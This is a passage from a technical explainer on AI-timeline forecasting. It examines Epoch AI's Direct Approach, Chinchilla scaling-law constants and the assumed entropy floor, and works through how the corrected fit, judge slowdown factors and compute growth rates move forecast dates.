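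An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and adds up the evidence token by token. Starting from even odds, the judge stops at 90% confidence in either answer, which means odds of 9 to 1, or 2.20 nats. The judge is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the average total is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Therefore

average number of tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

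This version of the formula treats tokens as independent. To apply it to text, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, so the evidence still grows at the same average rate over a long passage.

In the original Chinchilla fit, the 70-billion-parameter model has a reducible loss of 0.227 nats, so an ideal judge would need only about eight tokens to tell its text from human text. People need many more because they miss most of the evidence. If a judge picks up one fiftieth of it, the number rises about 50-fold, to roughly 390 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu call this multiplier the slowdown factor, and they call the number of tokens a judge needs the model's k-performance. They illustrate k-performance with a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the grandmaster could rarely identify it within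 a single game.

### A paper-length example

Suppose that a model has to pass for a human scientist over 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the length of an average scientific paper, and that the judge has a slowdown factor of 50. The reducible loss can then be at most 1.76 × 50 / 5,600, or 0.0157 nats per token. Adding the original floor of 1.6934 gives a loss target of 1.709 nats per token.

The next step is to find the compute. With the original constants and the best split between model size and data, the Chinchilla formula reduces to

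reducible loss = 814 × (C/6)^(−0.1548)

where C is the number of operations. A reducible loss of 0.0157 takes about 1.7 × 10³¹ operations, or 29 million times as many as Chinchilla used. The model would have about 100 trillion parameters and train on 27 quadrillion tokens. Spread over the 2.14 billion pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2026, that would be about 13 million tokens per page.

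Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute lets the model pass for only 43% longer, and passing for ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute. The slowdown factor has an equally large effect, as the table shows for a text of 5,600 tokens.

| Slowdown factor | Highest reducible loss (nats per token) | Loss target | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0003 | 1.694 | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
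| 10 | 0.0031 | 1.697 | 5.5 × 10³⁵ |
| 50 | 0.0157 | 1.709 | 1.7 × 10³¹ |
| 250 | 0.0785 | 1.772 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

All four targets are within 0.08 nats of the floor, but the later correction moved the floor by 0.12 nats. E affects the compute calculation only indirectly. The reducible loss depends only on the size and data terms, but those terms come from the same fit as E, and a fit with a different floor has different exponents.

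### The interactive model

In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model that turns compute requirements into dates. It runs many simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs.

| Input | Default values |
|---|---|
| Length over which the AI must pass as human | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens |
| Slowdown factor | Median of 53, with 70% of values between 10 and 290 |
| Investment | $61 million for the largest training run in 2023, growing towards a cap of 0.014% to 1.46% of world output |
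| Hardware | 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2023, rising with the trend in graphics processors and with specialization |
| Algorithmic progress | About 2.5 times less compute for the same performance each year, adjusted for differences from computer vision and subject to a limit |

The ranges for length and the investment cap are 80% intervals. The first two inputs come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of all. The median length is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. Combined with the median slowdown factor, it allows a reducible loss of only 0.0044 nats. Reaching that loss takes about 6 × 10³⁴ operations under the original constants.

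Epoch AI then gives less weight to requirements near or below 10²⁵ operations, because training runs of about that size had not produced transformative AI. It also moves every requirement closer to 10²⁵, shrinking the distance to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI made this second adjustment because the method gives an upper bound, and chose its size by judgment. In each simulation, transformative AI arrives in the first year when the product of investment, operations per dollar and algorithmic gains exceeds the requirement.

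The version on Epoch AI's website gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. Earlier versions gave later medians. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports 2036 for the 2023 version, and Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024) reports 2033. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress, but its list of updates doesn't explain the later move from 2033 to 2029.

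Epoch AI warns that these dates do not reflect its authors' overall views. Besiroglu told Henshall that researchers at Epoch AI tended to expect slower progress than the model suggested.

The dates depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer from May 2024, tried several alternative inputs when the default median was 2033. Requiring the AI to pass the test on texts ten times as long moved the median to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076.

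Hadshar replaced some of the economic and technical inputs with estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The experts' estimates moved the median from 2036 to 2052, and those of the superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, moved it to 2065. Slower growth in spending made the most difference.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The researchers would compare the volunteers' speed with an ideal judge's. But they would need the model's reducible loss to calculate the ideal judge's speed, so an error in the estimated floor would also distort the measured slowdown factor.

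### Why the requirement is an upper bound

The method assumes that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's scientific papers had a consistent flaw that human papers lack, a good enough judge could use it to tell them apart. The reverse does not hold, since a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. AI might therefore transform the economy long before it could imitate people closely, and developers might find ways to automate research that need less compute than imitation. For these reasons, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the compute requirement as a soft upper bound. Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on compute, conditional on the scaling law and the other assumptions holding.

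Critics of the assumption say that someone can imitate a skill without having it. Henshall gives the example of Russell Crowe, who played the mathematician John Nash in a film without becoming a better mathematician. Epoch AI's researchers reply that language models learn to reason as they get larger, rather than only imitating reasoning. The test also addresses part of the objection, because a judge who can check new proofs would soon tell an actor from a mathematician.

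The argument is harder to extend to experiments. A model at the floor could identify plausible measurements, but not the one an instrument would show. It could invent data with the right statistics, and a judge who saw only the paper could not tell that the data were invented. Barnett accepts that science requires more than good thinking, and says he mainly wanted to forecast when models could reason reliably over long texts. The compute requirement is therefore more plausible as an upper bound for reasoning than for automating science.

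### Whether the fitted constant is really entropy

One objection is that E describes a particular architecture and training method, and that other models could level off at a different loss. Barnett agreed that a limited context window, for example, could keep a model from reaching the entropy of the language, but argued that E should match that entropy if the range of possible models is wide enough.

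The upper bound still holds if a better architecture reaches the target with less compute. It fails if part of E is divergence that this kind of model can never remove. If that part were 0.05 nats, a judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would need at most about 1,760 tokens to identify the model's writing, however much compute went into training. The model could then never go undetected over a full paper. For the bound to hold in the worked example, the permanent divergence must be less than 0.0157 nats, about half the standard error of the corrected floor.

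Sempere raised the related concern that the formula has many adjustable constants and that researchers can estimate E only by estimating the others, which makes E a "dangling parameter". He still saw value in a forecast that depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

Losses measured in 2026 show how much the estimate of the floor matters even without a long extrapolation. On recent web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is 0.0167 nats per byte above Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate of the floor, so a judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would need about 5,300 bytes, roughly a fifth of an average scientific paper, to identify the model's writing. With the lowest floor in their range, 0.260, the judge would need about 1,200 bytes. With the highest, the model is already at the floor and no judge could ever identify its writing.

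### Whether a low average loss is enough

The same reducible loss can come from many subtle differences or from a few obvious ones. Sempere pointed out that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from people except for occasional giveaways, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model copies human writing perfectly, except that 1.6% of its tokens are ones that no person would write. Its reducible loss is −ln 0.984, or about 0.016 nats, which is roughly the target in the worked example. But a 5,600-token paper would contain about 90 glaring errors, and a reader would reach the first after about 60 tokens on average.

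A fixed slowdown factor misses this because people notice obvious errors immediately, even if they are slow to use subtle statistical evidence. Sempere also doubted that judges would keep updating too slowly, since they could notice the habit and correct for it. He suggested that people may instead sometimes misread which way the evidence points.

Averaging over different kinds of text causes a similar problem. If scientific papers make up 1% of the tokens and account for all of the 0.0157 nats, the model's reducible loss on papers is 1.57 nats per token. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would then need only about 56 tokens of a paper. A low loss on a broad mixture of text therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can write convincing scientific papers.

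### Web text and scientific writing

The Chinchilla law describes a mixture of mostly web pages and books, but the target concerns scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law strictly applies only to the models and data used to derive it. Barnett replied to critics that he had no scaling data for more relevant text and would use such data if it became available. Epoch AI says it accounted for the mismatch when choosing its inputs.

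Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a rule for predicting one dataset's loss from another's, which gives an idea of how much the type of text could matter. If scientific writing were related to web text as StarCoder is to FineWeb-Edu, a reducible loss of 0.0157 on scientific text would correspond to about 0.035 on web text. By the Chinchilla formula, the required compute would then fall by a factor of about 170. This is only an illustration, because code is not scientific writing and the calculation extends the rule to much lower reducible losses than they measured. For a different kind of text, the required compute could rise.

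The web-based law could therefore be a useful starting point for other kinds of text, but it would not necessarily give an upper bound for them. To get an upper bound for scientific writing, forecasters would need to fit a scaling law to that writing, and they would still have to extrapolate the law to within a few hundredths of a nat of its floor.

### The correction that the model did not include

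Epoch AI published the corrected Chinchilla constants in April 2024. The Direct Approach does not depend on any particular fit, so the old constants are easy to replace. When Convergence Analysis replaced them in a version of Epoch AI's published notebook, the median date moved ten years earlier. Convergence Analysis also reported that Epoch AI intended to update the interactive model.

Epoch AI does not appear to have done so. The list of updates on its page ends in March 2024, when Epoch switched off the interactive features, and the page still describes the original Chinchilla law. It also gives A as 306 instead of 406, probably by mistake.

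The model allows for some uncertainty in the constants by drawing A, B and the two exponents from normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. But if it draws them independently, as the description suggests, many of the resulting formulas don't fit the training runs. For example, lowering the data exponent by 0.05 while leaving B unchanged raises the predicted loss of a language model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens from 2.53 to about 3.6. A better method would draw whole sets of constants that fit the measured losses, such as those from bootstrapping.

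### What forecasters use in 2026

In 2024, the Direct Approach was one of several prominent models of AI timelines. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review by Zershaaneh Qureshi, found that many predictions relied on the idea that more compute would keep making AI more capable. But that idea doesn't require a loss target, and some leading forecasters now extrapolate from performance on tasks.

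For example, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, moved the group's median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years compared with its April 2025 model, mainly because the group changed how it modeled the automation of AI research. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's stated reasons include a new version of METR's time horizons and results from newly tested models. METR, which evaluates AI, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

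Researchers still use predicted losses over shorter ranges, for example to estimate a larger model's benchmark scores from the scores of small models. Forecasts based on time horizons don't need an entropy floor, but they need an assumption about which horizon is long enough, just as the Direct Approach needs one about the length of text.

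## How the assumed floor moves a forecast date

A forecast of when a model will reach a target loss can use an absolute target, which is a fixed loss such as 1.85 nats per token, or a relative target, which is a fixed distance above the floor such as 0.05 nats per token. The Direct Approach uses relative targets. The corrected Chinchilla constants move the forecast date later for absolute targets and earlier for relative ones. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, the shift is about four years for the 1.85 target and about two years for the 0.05 target.

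### The compute needed for a given reducible loss

In the Chinchilla formula, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has a reducible loss of A/N^α + B/D^β. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6ND. For a fixed C, a model that is 1% larger can train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by about α%, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel, so

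α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives the best model size:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Both terms then shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and their sum is

reducible loss = K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K = 6^γ × A × G^(−α) × (1 + α/β). For the original constants, γ is 0.3392 × 0.2849 / 0.6241, or 0.1548, and K is about 1,075. For the refit, γ is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or 0.1783, and K is about 2,709. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, which is 88 times in the original fit and 49 times in the refit.

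| Compute (operations) | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit | Reducible loss, original fit | Reducible loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 10²² | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.79 | 1.88 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.74 | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The two fits agree at 10²⁰ operations, well inside the range of DeepMind's runs. With more compute, the refit predicts a higher loss, because its floor is higher, but a lower reducible loss, because it approaches that floor faster. The correction therefore delays a forecast based on reaching a given loss, but brings forward one based on reaching a given reducible loss.

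### Absolute and relative targets

To find the compute for an absolute target T, we subtract the floor and invert the formula:

C = (K / (T − E))^(1/γ)

With a target of 1.85, the original fit leaves 1.85 − 1.6934 = 0.1566 nats of reducible loss. Dividing its K by this gives about 6,860, and raising that to the power 1/γ = 6.458 gives 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The refit leaves only 0.0328 nats. Dividing its K by this gives about 82,600, and raising that to the power 1/γ = 5.609 gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, about 630 times as many. The best model for reaching the target has about 120 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion training tokens under the original fit, and 6.5 trillion parameters and 96 trillion tokens under the refit.

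A relative target sets the distance from the floor directly, so E drops out of the calculation. With a target of 0.05, the required compute is (1,075 / 0.05)^6.458, or 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations, in the original fit. In the refit it is (2,709 / 0.05)^5.609, or 3.6 × 10²⁶, about 27 times less.

| Target (nats per token) | Original fit (operations) | Refit (operations) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2.00 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
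| Loss of 1.90 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 times as much |
| Loss of 1.85 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 630 times as much |
| Loss of 1.80 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Never reached | |
| 0.10 above the floor | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 times less |
| 0.05 above the floor | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 27 times less |
| 0.0157 above the floor | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 72 times less |

The last row is the target from the Direct Approach's paper-length example.

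The refit's higher floor raises the compute needed to reach an absolute loss target, but its faster decline in loss lowers it. With the original floor of 1.6934 and the refit's other constants, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about a tenth of the compute required under the original fit. Raising the floor to the refit's 1.8172 then increases the requirement about 6,400-fold. For relative targets, only the faster decline matters, so the required compute falls.

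The assumed floor has little effect on forecasts for absolute loss targets close to what models have already reached. In the refit, raising the floor by 0.01 nats multiplies the compute needed by 1.4 for a target of 2.00, but by almost 8 for a target of 1.85. A forecaster predicting when a model will reach 2.00 can nearly ignore the dispute over whether the floor is 1.69 or 1.82.

The conclusion that the 1.80 target will never be reached is also uncertain, because the refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 28% chance that the floor is below 1.80, in which case that target could be reached. There is also about a 14% chance that the floor is above 1.85, which would rule out the 1.85 target. A forecast with an absolute target this close to the floor has no meaningful average date, because there is some probability that the target is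 never reached.

### Converting compute into years

If the compute available for training grows by a factor g each year, multiplying the required compute by r moves the forecast date by log r / log g years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the refit delays a loss of 1.85 by 4.0 years because it requires 630 times as much compute, and brings a reducible loss of 0.05 forward by 2.0 years because it requires 1/27 as much.

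Both shifts are shortened as developers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The most suitable estimate for a loss target comes from 2024, when Epoch AI compared how well 231 language models predicted text. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

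Newer estimates based on other measures are often close to this. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also covers gains unrelated to training, uses the falling price of running open models to estimate a gain of about 3 times a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 for a rate of this kind, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, reports rates that are somewhat higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

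The published range is wider still, at 3 to 60 times a year according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The top figure matches the one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an AI safety research institute. That paper measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score on an index of benchmarks has fallen, and it averages over capability levels with subjective weights. Benchmark scores can improve through better data or further training without a matching fall in loss, so a rate of 60 is a poor guide to loss targets.

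At the other extreme, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier progress to compute. Over its sample period, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. If the two keep growing in that proportion, efficiency rises about 1.5-fold a year when compute grows 5-fold a year.

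Growth in compute could slow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that they will reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers used more chips to compensate. Leading laboratories have also expanded faster than the total supply of AI chips. Once they use a much larger share of that supply, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so 2.5-fold growth is a reasonable slow case.

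| Assumption | Yearly growth factor | Delay for a loss of 1.85 (years) | Advance for a reducible loss of 0.05 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply only | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Training compute only | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Chip supply and 3-fold algorithmic gains | 7.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Training compute and 3-fold algorithmic gains | 15 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Training compute and 60-fold algorithmic gains | 300 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

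*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates the combined growth from hardware, investment and algorithms at about 10 times a year. At that rate, the shifts are 2.8 and 1.4 years.

Multiplying the two growth rates is valid only if an algorithmic improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the past gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, and that the benefit of this change depends on scale. This kind of improvement changes the exponent γ as well as K, so an estimate from one scale can be badly wrong at another.

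Better algorithms can't take a model below the true entropy floor, so if the floor is 1.82, no rate of algorithmic progress will produce a loss of 1.80. If part of the fitted 1.82 instead comes from limitations of the models DeepMind trained, a better architecture could reach 1.80, but the fitted formula could not be used to predict when.

### Moving the floor by one standard error

A simple test of a forecast is to move E, the assumed floor, up or down by its standard error of 0.03 and leave the other constants alone. With the refit's original constants, reaching a target of 1.85 takes 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations. This falls to 9.9 × 10²⁵ with the lower floor and rises to 3.7 × 10³³ with the higher one. If compute grows 5-fold each year, the forecast date moves 2.3 years earlier or 8.6 years later.

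This test exaggerates the uncertainty, because adding 0.03 to E also adds 0.03 to the predicted loss of every DeepMind training run. The measured losses, which Besiroglu and colleagues could read to within about 0.01, rule out a formula that is wrong by 0.03 everywhere. In a proper refit, the other constants change with E. A higher floor then comes with a faster decline in loss, which partly offsets the extra compute.

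We can approximate such a refit by keeping the predicted losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations fixed and solving for new values of K and γ. With a floor of 1.7872, γ falls to 0.169, and with a floor of 1.8472, it rises to 0.188. Halfway between the two fixed points on a logarithmic scale, both curves are within about 0.006 nats of the original refit, so it would be hard to tell from the data which of the three fits best.

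| Target | E − 0.03, others fixed | E + 0.03, others fixed | E − 0.03, others refitted | E + 0.03, others refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1.90 | 1.1 years earlier | 1.6 years later | 0.6 years earlier | 0.9 years later |
| Loss of 1.85 | 2.3 years earlier | 8.6 years later | 1.6 years earlier | 7.4 years later |
| 0.05 above the floor | No change | No change | 0.7 years later | 0.7 years earlier |

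For a target of 1.90, refitting removes almost half of the apparent uncertainty. Refitting helps much less for a target of 1.85 with the higher floor, because that target is less than 0.003 nats above the floor and reaching it requires enormous compute even with a steep curve.

For the relative target, the simple test has the opposite fault. It shows no uncertainty, so a forecaster who varied only E in the Direct Approach would wrongly conclude that the floor doesn't matter.

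When the fit includes the five outlying runs, the constants change together, giving a floor of 1.89 and a γ of 0.196. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.05 then takes about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 6 times fewer than in the main refit and 170 times fewer than in the original. A total loss of 1.85 becomes impossible because it is below the floor. Including these five runs, out of 245, therefore makes the forecast date for the reducible-loss target a little over a year earlier.

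### The remaining gap on 2026 web text

The assumed floor also affects forecasts that start from current models. On recent web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is 0.016 nats per byte above Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' best estimate of the floor, 0.074 above their lowest estimate, and equal to their highest.

Suppose one forecaster waits for a model within 0.01 nats per byte of the floor, and another waits for a loss of 0.32. The table uses γ = 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit and an assumed 5-fold yearly growth in compute, starting from the amount DeepSeek used.

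| Floor (nats per byte) | Remaining gap | To get within 0.01 of the floor | To reach a loss of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.074 | 72,000 times the compute, 7.0 years | 3 times the compute, 0.7 years |
| 0.317 | 0.016 | 16 times the compute, 1.7 years | 24,000 times the compute, 6.3 years |
| 0.334 | 0 | Already reached | Never reached |

The years are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the Chinchilla exponent applies to DeepSeek's models or to this text. A lower floor should also come with a lower exponent. With the original fit's exponent of 0.155, getting within 0.01 of the lowest floor would take about 8 years rather than 7. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact exponent. The absolute target is nearer than the relative one with the lowest floor, and further away with the best estimate.

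At 4.5 bytes per token, the gaps of 0.016 and 0.074 correspond to about 0.07 and 0.33 nats per token. With the larger gap, a leading open model of 2026 would be further from its floor than the 2022 model was from its own under either Chinchilla fit (0.16 or 0.23 nats). These results don't contradict each other, because the texts differ, but they suggest that either the lowest floor for web text is too low or the Chinchilla floors are too high.

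### How the floor compares with other inputs

In the Direct Approach, the choice of fit affects the forecast date less than the assumptions about human judges do. The median settings in Epoch AI's interactive model allow a reducible loss of 0.0044 nats per token. Reaching that loss takes about 210 times less compute in the refit than in the original fit. If effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) grows 15-fold a year, the refit moves the date about two years earlier.

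The required compute depends on roughly the sixth power of the judges' slowdown factor. The 70% range for the slowdown, about 10 to 290, therefore changes the requirement by a factor of about 3 billion, or 8 years at the same growth rate. The 80% range for the length of text changes it by a factor of about 16 trillion, or 11 years. These ranges come from a staff poll, whereas the two fits are alternative readings of the same data, so their effects are only roughly comparable.

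A small change to the slowdown factor can affect the compute requirement about as much as replacing the fit. When Convergence Analysis narrowed the factor's 80% range from 6.6–433 to 5–100, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2039. The change lowers the range's geometric midpoint from about 53 to about 22, which raises the compute requirement about 280-fold. Replacing the fit lowers the requirement by nearly as much.

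The growth rate, by contrast, scales the whole wait. A target that needs 10 million times the compute of today's largest training run is 6 years away at 15-fold yearly growth, 8 years away at 7.5-fold growth and almost 18 years away at 2.5-fold growth. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers also differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, more than twice the 27-fold effect of the refit on a reducible loss of 0.05.

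Convergence Analysis ran the only published test of the corrected constants, using Epoch AI's notebook, and found a larger shift in dates than the calculations above. The median compute requirement fell from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%, and by 2050 from 43% to 62%. Including the five outliers made the dates earlier still, as expected for a relative target.

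The fall in compute is about what the formulas here predict, since a target that takes 10³⁶ operations in the original fit takes about 3 × 10³³ in the refit. But at 15-fold annual growth, a hundredfold reduction would bring the date forward by less than two years, not ten. The shift is probably larger because growth in the simulation has slowed by the 2040s. In the specification that Epoch AI published for its interactive model, typical values put training budgets near their cap, and algorithmic progress near its limit, before 2040. The notebook uses somewhat different assumptions, but if it has similar limits, each factor of ten in the requirement adds far more time after that point than before it.

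The same slowdown would make any error in the floor shift the forecast date more for distant targets. In simulations with an early median, the correction can shift the date less. Convergence Analysis found that the interactive model's median could not fall many years before 2033 because of the default adjustment for past training runs.
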